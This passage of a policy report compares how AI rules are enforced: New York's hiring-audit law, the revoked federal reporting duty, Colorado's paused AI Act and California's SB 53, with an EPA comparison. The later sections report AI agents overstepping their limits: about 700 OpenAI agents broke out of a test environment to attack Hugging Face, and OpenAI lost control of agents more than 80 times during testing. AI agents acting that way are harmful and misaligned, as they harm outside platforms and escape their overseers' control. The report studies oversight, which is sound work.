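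The audit centers on the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female ones. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure, although a plaintiff could then use it as evidence in a discrimination suit.

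Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and notes that the law leaves unclear whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. *NYC Local Law 144*, by the hiring-software vendor Bryq, counts each candidate who gets no notice as a separate violation, in which case a large employer's penalties could be far higher.

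The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). Bryq reports that the Department went through two rounds of proposed rules in between and missed an intermediate date of 15 April. The gap was similar to the EU's year without enforcement, though shorter, but nobody seems to have counted audits during those six months. Wright and colleagues started collecting data a week after enforcement began.

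### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues made the first proper measurement. They trained 155 Cornell University students to act like job seekers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each. They recorded anything that might be a bias audit or a notice, and the researchers removed the false positives. Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything, and found two more audits.

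In total, 18 employers (5 percent) had published audits and 13 (3 percent) had published notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published audits and 12 had published notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The sample probably makes employers in general look more compliant than they are. The researchers drew it from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates and from a ranking of internship providers. They also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search that summer, which raises the compliance rate. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

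A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations. Some are innocent, such as the employer not using this kind of tool or posting its audit on a page the students did not find. Others are violations. The employer may never have heard of the law, may be using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and decided to keep it private.

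Most of the difficulty comes from the possibility that an employer uses an AI hiring tool but has decided for itself that the law does not cover it. Under the Department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much their recruiters are supposed to defer to it, which outsiders cannot check.

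Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. They can count the employers who have visibly complied, but they can't tell how many should have. The AI Accountability Lab had a milder form of the same problem with its list of missing training-data summaries, because the launch of an AI model is public. A recruiter can start sorting CVs by score without any public announcement.

Employers' replies to Consumer Reports suggest how they used their discretion. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. It would appear in the data as having no posted audit, although the law had changed its behaviour more than that of many employers who posted one.

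### About half of the first audits had no successor

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites until early November 2024. They found 44 audit reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. The reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98 percent of those companies used applicant-tracking software. Such software often ranks or scores applicants, but the law does not cover systems that only store applications, so the gap between 2 and 98 percent does not show how many companies broke the law.

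| Period searched | Researchers | Audit reports found |
|---|---|---|
| July to early August 2023 | Wright and colleagues (pilot) | 19 (14 from employers, 5 from vendors) |
| 24 October to 9 November 2023 | Wright and colleagues | 18 (all from employers) |
| July 2023 to early November 2024 | Gerchick and colleagues | 44 (25 for 2023, the other 19 for 2024) |

The rows overlap and use different methods, so they don't form a series. Still, the pilot search found 19 reports within a month of the start of enforcement, and more than a year of further searching raised the number for 2023 only to 25. Most of the employers that responded to the law seem to have done so for the start date, with few joining them after it passed without visible consequences.

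An audit expires after a year, so employers had to decide again in 2024 whether to get a new one. Gerchick and colleagues found successors for 13 of the 25 reports for 2023, and six reports for 2024 that had no predecessor. The 2024 total was therefore 19, about a quarter lower than in 2023.

This is the closest the AI record comes to a rate of decay in compliance. Renewal is a good test of habit because the employer has to pay the auditor again. If all twelve missing successor audits are missing because employers stopped complying, visible compliance in the first group halved in roughly a year. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an audit from December 2023 would not have expired by early November 2024, some employers may have stopped using the tool, and the researchers may have missed a few reports. Enforcement was also never firm to begin with, so employers may simply have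 learned over twelve months that the Department was not checking.

Old audits can also disappear when employers comply. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. They began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had preserved it properly. Wright and colleagues describe an employer that took its audit down before the students started searching. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic categories. The employer did not reply to questions, and it may just have stopped using the tool in New York. The city keeps no central collection where people could look up earlier audits.

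The reports that did appear were often thin. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, yet Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86 percent of the 116 separate audits in the reports. An auditor who lacks enough real applicants may use test data, and in one case the applicants' scores had come from a random-number generator. Such an audit cannot show whether the tool treats anyone unfairly, but an employer can post it and appear to comply.

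### Two complaints in two years

On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the Department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The most detailed summary of the review is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which has a commercial interest in employers taking the law seriously because it produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Their summary agrees with DLA Piper's account where the two overlap.

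The Department had relied mainly on complaints from the public, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The state auditors tested the complaint process by making 12 calls to 311, the city's general hotline, and three reached the right place. Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

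Better call handling would help with only the smaller part of the problem. People complain when they know something has gone wrong, as a tenant without heating does, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether software ranked her too low or a recruiter skipped her CV. The required notice is supposed to tell her, so an employer who illegally fails to send it also removes her reason to suspect a violation. Even if she learns about the tool, whether the law covers it depends on how heavily recruiters weigh its score. Local Law 144 also gives job seekers no right to sue.

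An example with invented numbers shows how little one can learn about compliance from the number of complaints. In this example, 10,000 applicants go through covered tools without the required notice. One in 100 suspects it, one in ten of those calls the Department, and one call in four gets through, as in the auditors' test. The Department then hears from two or three people. One would therefore expect two complaints both in a city where nearly everyone complies and in one where thousands of violations go unseen.

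The Department nevertheless took some comfort from the small number of complaints. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) records the then commissioner telling the City Council in June 2025 that the Department had not received a significant number. Mayuga also said that the Department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, that the administration which passed the law had provided no new resources for it, and that an "education-first approach" would continue. Any employer's lawyer could read this unusually frank public description of weak enforcement. Journalists had been drawing similar conclusions for some time. SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, quoted the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless".

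### One problem, or at least seventeen

The Department once went beyond complaints and reviewed the published audits of 32 companies. It found one problem. The state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company can have several violations, and the Comptroller's staff called them potential because nobody had investigated them fully.

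DLA Piper reports that the Department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. The Department also did not consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to provide technical help. It could quickly check whether an audit existed, but said it lacked the expertise to judge whether the audit's data made sense. Employers could therefore expect a formally complete document to pass.

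The Department's choice of companies matters more than the violations it missed. According to Timko and Schmidt, it took its 32 names from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, which listed employers that had already posted audits. The review left out the hundreds of employers for which the students had found nothing. An employer that tried to comply but posted a flawed audit therefore ran a small risk of detection, while one that posted nothing ran almost none.

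Accounts differ on whether the Department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the Department rarely used it. The review of the 32 companies shows that it could at least read websites without waiting for a complaint. The state auditors also suggested places to find leads, such as federal discrimination cases that name employers or vendors of hiring tools.

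### A stricter agency, but no visible recovery

In its reply, the Department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to clarify how people can complain, train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. The Department declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had found, although it might look at some.

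The Department got a new commissioner within weeks. Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the Department's actions under Levine up to early April: a lawsuit to shut down a delivery company, a settlement of more than $5 million over delivery workers' pay, and a campaign against employment agencies that charge illegal fees. None of the actions it lists falls under Local Law 144.

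The employment-agency cases are a useful comparison because they involve the same Department and also protect job seekers. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, one agency has to pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution. A person who has paid an illegal fee knows how much it was and who took it. The Department can evidently punish employers and recruiters when the victims can see the harm.

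By autumn, AI had moved up the city's agenda. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine gave a speech around the start of October setting out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, notes that the Department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

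As of early December 2026, there is no publicly reported fine under Local Law 144, no announced review of employers beyond the original 32, and no count of posted audits more recent than Gerchick and colleagues' figures, which end in November 2024. Compliance may have begun to recover without anyone measuring it, because warnings from law firms can make employers think a fine is more likely before the city acts. But those warnings come mostly from firms that sell legal advice or audits, and they remain conditional. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said that compliance demands could tighten quickly "if" the Department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

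### Scope, fines and legal advice

Factors other than weak enforcement could also explain why there are so few audits. Employers may believe the law does not cover them, find the fines too small to matter, or be following legal advice not to publish.

There is good evidence that the law's scope is unclear. Nearly nine in ten employers who answered Consumer Reports said they were exempt. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law does not define key terms clearly. Some employers even seem to have complied without thinking they had to. One posted a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

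But an employer's own decision about whether the law covers its tool stands only because nobody checks it. If the Department regularly asked recruiters to show how they use their scores, companies with weak arguments for exemption would have to worry about losing that exemption. Much of what looks like a drafting problem is therefore also an enforcement problem. Scope is also a weaker explanation for the missing renewals. An employer that posted an audit in 2023 had usually accepted that the law covered its tool. To claim an exemption later, it would have had to change how it used the tool, or at least how it described that use.

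The size of the fine probably mattered less than the chance of being fined. An employer that saw a 1 percent chance of being fined the full $547,500 for a year's violation would face an expected cost of $5,475. Tripling the fine would raise that to $16,425, while raising the chance to 10 percent would raise it to $54,750. With no known fines, even 1 percent may be too high an estimate. Higher penalties would start to matter once the Department had imposed a few fines.

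Legal advice is the most interesting of the three, because it gives employers a reason to break the law even if they expect to be caught. Posting an audit with a low impact ratio may attract a federal investigation or a private lawsuit, which can cost much more than the city's fine, and no federal rule protects employers who publish in good faith. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore see non-compliance as safer. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have an impact ratio below 0.8 for some group. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues collected were that low.

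The larger collection complicates this. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. An audit contains many ratios, so this can be true even if low ones are rare overall, but it does mean that plenty of employers published a number that their lawyers might have preferred to hide. Fear of lawsuits can't easily explain the missing notices either. A notice contains no statistics about race or sex, and yet the students found fewer notices than audits. (Some employers may have sent theirs by email, which would weaken the point.)

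The three reasons probably influenced different employers. Those with an arguable exemption probably claimed it, and some with embarrassing audit results probably kept them private. Both choices were safe because the Department was unlikely to question them. The two groups would respond differently to stricter enforcement, though. A few inspections might be enough to get employers with doubtful exemptions to comply, while a company withholding a bad audit would still compare the city's fine with the cost of a discrimination suit.

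## United States AI rules that were revoked, paused or left untested

New York City kept its AI hiring law in force but did little to enforce it, whereas President Donald Trump revoked a federal AI reporting duty on his first day back in office. Before Colorado's AI law took effect, the state postponed it and then agreed not to enforce it. California's law on catastrophic AI risks has applied since January 2026, but no penalties under it have been publicly reported.

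Of these three cases, only California's law is an unenforced rule like New York's. In the other two, a company that did nothing broke no law.

### The federal reporting duty and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and three days later told officials to remove regulatory obstacles to AI, according to Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going*, an anonymous blog post.

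The reports went to the government, not the public, so outsiders can't tell which developers filed them before the revocation or which stopped afterwards. The closest substitute evidence is what developers do where others can see it, such as letting government testers examine their models or publishing safety documents. The big developers had also promised much of this in voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and Apple in 2024. Those commitments never carried a penalty, and the revocation did not cancel them.

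In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where the company itself had published evidence. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed 76 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion.

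The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero in this category may only mean that a company keeps its security arrangements private, which can be sensible.

The evidence for these scores stops on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the revocation, so they are a baseline and can't show how much compliance lasted afterward. They do show roughly how much companies would document when p, the chance of punishment, was zero for breaking the promise itself, because the promises carried no penalty. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

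### Testing continued, but promises loosened

At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point Wang and colleagues awarded for sharing information with government. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. Eight months after the revocation, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with government testers in the US and Britain, although no rule required it.

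By June 2026, the number of developers with US testing agreements had risen to five. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the newcomers. They signed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the Safety Institute.

Those three agreements came after the White House had begun to worry about powerful models again, so they are weak evidence of what developers do when the government isn't interested. The continued testing in 2025 is better evidence, because the government had dropped the legal duty but kept the testers, and the companies went on using them. It is harder to establish how much the testers got to see and whether they had enough time with each model.

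The record on published safety information is worse. Hersey reported that civil-society groups thought Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a new way. A company that promises to publish a safety report at release can easily interpret that promise loosely if it also decides what counts as a release.

The broadest measure is an annual index that scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, almost back to its 2023 level of 37. The table shows the changes for six companies alongside their scores on the White House commitments.

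| Company | White House commitments met, end of 2024 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Submitted its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | no |
| Google | 77% | −6 | yes |
| Amazon | 67% | −2 | yes |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | yes |
| Mistral | not a signatory | −37 | no |

The average score fell partly because Wan and colleagues made the test harder for 2025, rewriting many of the indicators, and scored some secretive companies, such as xAI, for the first time. The 2024 average had also been raised by a new procedure in which companies submitted reports containing information they had never published before. But the same new indicators applied to all six companies in the table, and Amazon's score fell by two points while Meta's fell by 29. Some developers also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed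 its computing and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

At least part of the decline in scores probably had causes other than the revocation, perhaps competition or the growing number of copyright suits over training data. The executive order required reports to the government, while the index measures what companies disclose publicly. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, even though it is a French company that had never signed the White House commitments and had little at stake in US policy.

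In a safety framework, an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do if it finds them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of these frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul, and traced what happened to about 700 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions.

More than half of the existing commitments changed from one version to the next, and 230 of those 306 changes (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks grew longer even as they loosened. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the documents independently. However, weakenings still far outnumbered strengthenings when Zhu had different models code a sample.

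An early version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". According to Zhu, the next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. OpenAI continued to give government testers access after dropping the commitment.

The loosening began before Trump returned to office. Anthropic's first major revision, in October 2024, weakened, removed or relocated 47 commitments and strengthened ten.

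### Why developers carried on without a duty

Customers are one plausible reason. The three highest scorers in Wan and colleagues' index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which often have to vouch for the software they use. That would explain published documentation quite well, but government testing less well, because customers seldom see the test results.

EU and California regulators probably mattered more to the largest developers. The EU's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and California's law followed five months later. A company that has to write a safety framework for both gains almost nothing by dropping it after a federal revocation. The period between the revocation and the EU's start date, when neither the federal government nor the EU required anything of this kind, lasted only 194 days, and every developer knew the EU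 date in advance. The revocation therefore did not test whether safety practices survive without a regulator.

Hersey saw the voluntary testing largely as an attempt to avoid strict US and British rules. A company with this motive would probably favour practices that are cheap and visible to politicians, and the testing agreements are both. If legislators lost all interest in AI safety, a company acting only on this motive would have no reason to continue testing, whereas one whose customers demanded the tests would carry on.

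Staff and habit are the hardest explanations to judge from outside. By January 2025, developers had hired safety teams and built testing into their release schedules, and it would have been odd to dismantle these within weeks. But people following a routine tend to reuse last year's document with few changes, and companies that rewrite more than half of their commitments between versions are evidently reconsidering them. Habit may therefore explain why developers still ran the tests, but it is a poor explanation of what they wrote in their frameworks.

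### Colorado stops before it starts

Colorado's AI Act, enacted in 2024, covers AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a flat or a loan. It would have required developers and deployers to assess these systems' effects and run a programme to manage the risks. The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators couldn't agree on a rewrite and postponed it to 30 June.

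In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, arguing that parts of the law were unconstitutional. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side some weeks later. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, on 27 April a federal court approved a joint request to suspend the case and ordered Colorado not to open investigations in the meantime.

The order also barred investigations of any violation that occurred up to 14 days after the court's decision on xAI's request to block the law. Colorado thus gave up the option of penalizing those violations later, which might have kept p above zero during the pause.

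Accounts differ on who was covered by the attorney general's promise not to enforce the law. Baker McKenzie describes it as covering enforcement in general. JetStream Security's *Colorado Hits Pause on Its Landmark AI Law*, a brief from a software vendor, reports that the attorney general agreed not to act against xAI. If the promise covered only xAI, any other company would still have had to prepare for 30 June.

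The difference soon stopped mattering because the state replaced the law. The signed act, SB26-189, moves the start to January 2027 and drops the mandatory bias audits. Companies mainly have to tell people when AI has influenced a decision about them and offer a human review. A company that breaks the new rules gets 90 days to fix the problem.

There is very little evidence on whether companies kept preparing while this was happening. Most of the original duties would have produced internal documents, and a business with a half-finished impact assessment in April 2026 had no reason to tell anyone whether it completed the work in May. Baker McKenzie advised clients to keep a governance programme based on the voluntary framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. JetStream Security warned that "wait and see" was itself a risk. Both firms sell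 services to companies that follow such advice, and neither reports how many companies followed it.

Companies had a clear incentive to wait if they doubted the law would start on time. Suppose a deployer could prepare early for $200,000, or wait and do the same work in a rush for $300,000 only if the law took effect on schedule. Waiting would cost less on average if the chance of an on-time start was below two in three. After one postponement, and with a governor who had publicly expressed concern about the law's effect on industry, many companies could reasonably have put the chance lower than that. Waiting turned out to be the right choice, because the state abolished the bias audits these companies would have paid for.

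A company that has watched this happen once will expect it again, which makes the January 2027 date less credible. The effect resembles that of a visible lapse in monitoring, but it comes from doubt about whether the rule will ever apply, which hiring more inspectors would not remove.

### California's law and the first alleged breach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the only one of the three rules that companies must currently follow. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They also have to publish a report with each new model and tell a state office about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

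The law mostly lets the company decide what goes in its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed it up as a duty to adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

The first allegation came within six weeks. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework prescribes extra safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

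OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the new model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

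Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently, and that in any case OpenAI should have settled what the documents meant before the release.

Whoever is right about the text, the law has a design weakness, because a developer that writes its own standard is also the first to interpret it. As with the scope of New York's hiring law, the company's reading stands until an official challenges it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is still no publicly reported action over the February release.

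In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the assessments were missing, OpenAI had less room for argument than in February, when the dispute was over the meaning of a clause.

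Two allegations from one watchdog don't show how well the industry complies. Zhu's collection of frameworks comes closer to measuring this, because SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For each change to a commitment, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn from the company's own account of the revision that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If not, Zhu called the change silent.

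In the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, 60 percent of the changes were silent, compared with 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made anything worse, and Zhu doesn't claim that it did, but there is no sign of improvement. SB 53 also doesn't require a list of changes, so a company can justify a revision in general terms, leave out most of the details and still comply.

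xAI has the clearest gap in the collection. It made 44 material changes to its framework in June 2026, and Zhu found no published account of them. If xAI is large enough for the law to cover it fully, it had to publish a justification. That would be a simpler case for a prosecutor than GPT-5.3-Codex because it would require no interpretation.

Anthropic responded to the law's start date by issuing a separate compliance framework in December 2025, the month before the law took effect. The framework's commitment to justify changes within 30 days uses nearly the same words as the statute. Anthropic has since replaced the framework three times and withdrawn the earlier versions, so readers can't check its published list of changes against them.

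The fine is too small to give developers much reason to do more. A company counts as large if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of revenue, compared with 3 percent under the EU's rules. Even a developer certain of being caught might find paying the fine cheaper than delaying a major release by a week. The remaining deterrent is R, the damage from bad publicity, and OpenAI suffered some of that in February without any action by the state.

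### An incident outside the rule

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, eventually sued OpenAI, but over the July 2026 break-in during security testing. About 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

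The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. This was a gap in the law rather than a lapse in enforcement, because the law required no report of the attack and even a very active inspector would have had no violation to punish.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The company had not supported the law until the governor signed it. The request can be read cynically, because it also advertised how capable OpenAI's unreleased models were and came only in the last days of the legislative session.

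California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His department was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of breaking its own internal policies. Its caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Prosecutors can use broad laws like these where the specialised law has a gap.

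The filing also contains a rare figure on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the filing, it had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, or about a third. Some of the others may have been trivial, and a company could reasonably leave out an agent that opened the wrong folder. But outsiders couldn't have known about the other incidents until investigators with legal powers asked.

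Subpoenas did not secure full cooperation either, according to the complaint. It alleges that OpenAI answered them mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims yet.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and a court order against the practices, and these could cost OpenAI far more. The suit is the first public sign that California will pursue a frontier AI company over safety. It should make other developers think the state is more likely to act against reckless testing, though perhaps not against a badly worded framework.

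### Federal oversight returns

The US government had renewed its interest in AI safety before the Hugging Face attack. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring the most capable models to go through a government safety process before release. The executive order that followed in June was milder, and CSIS describes it as a voluntary framework in which companies may give the government early access to their models.

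On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos and a second model, Fable, after a report that users could get around the safeguards. Hengesbaugh writes in *Thought for the week* that Anthropic publicly disputed the government's concerns, but switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying while it challenged the order.

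That is the fastest and most complete compliance in any of these episodes, even though Anthropic thought the order was wrong. The compliance formula easily explains this. The order named one company and two products, and anyone with an account could see whether the models were still running, so detection was almost certain. The consequences of defying it were serious enough that Anthropic gave up more business than the order required. SB 53, by contrast, requires every large developer to follow its own document, but outsiders can only guess whether it has.

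Access returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. No published rule required it to do so. After watching a competitor lose two products overnight, OpenAI may have thought refusing was quite risky, which would be general deterrence. It may equally have wanted to stay on good terms with an administration that was still writing its policy.

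Later changes are harder to credit to federal oversight because they followed the Hugging Face attack. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. OpenAI had just attacked a well-known platform by accident and was facing state investigators, so it had enough reason to take these steps without federal prompting.

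Around the same time, OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House to strengthen their internal oversight and accept independent audits. The agreement is non-binding, like the one from 2023. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would still have to make the commitments more specific. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that vague wording made the earlier promises hard to check, and recommended that future ones state what evidence would show they had been kept.

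In an early sign of friction over outside scrutiny, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for the auditors reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

The federal voluntary framework and export order of June also concerned models that companies were about to release or had already released. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test environment, at a stage of development that neither measure was designed to cover.

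## US factories and power plants when environmental enforcement was suspended

At least twice, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has come close to suspending enforcement of rules it had enforced for years, then resumed it. The rules stayed in force throughout. None of the AI cases involves a regulator that stopped and restarted enforcement in this way. The EPA sent its inspectors home for a month during a federal government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19. In March 2020, it announced that it would excuse many violations caused by the COVID-19 pandemic, and the policy lasted until the end of August. Companies knew about both lapses while they lasted. Satellites recorded pollution during the first and air monitors during the second, so researchers had evidence that did not come from inspectors.

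### Thirty days without federal inspectors

In a US government shutdown, agencies whose funding has run out stop most of their work and send most of their staff home. The 2018–2019 shutdown lasted 35 days, from 22 December to 25 January. The EPA had enough money to run for another week, so its furlough lasted 30 days, from 29 December to 27 January. The number of EPA employees at work fell from more than 14,000 to fewer than 1,000, and nearly 600 pollution inspectors stayed at home.

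*Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2025) estimates what coal-fired power plants did during those 30 days. An earlier draft, *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (2020), describes the method in detail.

They were mainly interested in particulate matter, tiny particles that can travel deep into the lungs. There was no continuous record of it at the smokestacks, so they used NASA satellite readings of the haze within 3 kilometres of each of 204 plants. These readings continued when the EPA was closed.

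The furlough affected every plant on the same day, so Zhang and colleagues had no unaffected plants for comparison. They instead compared each plant with itself on the same calendar days in the five previous winters. If the air around a plant was 2 percent clearer than its five-year average from October to December and then 13 percent hazier during the furlough, the method would attribute a rise in haze of about 15 percent to the furlough. They also adjusted for rain, temperature, humidity, wind and the amount of electricity each plant generated.

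Haze near the plants rose by 15.4 percent compared with a baseline of late October to late December, and by 19.5 percent compared with December alone. The standard errors in the draft imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 29 percent for the first estimate, so a rise is likely but its size is quite uncertain. One reason is that clouds and snow often blocked the satellites' view, leaving about 24,000 daily haze readings, compared with about 104,000 plant-days of smokestack data for the same analysis.

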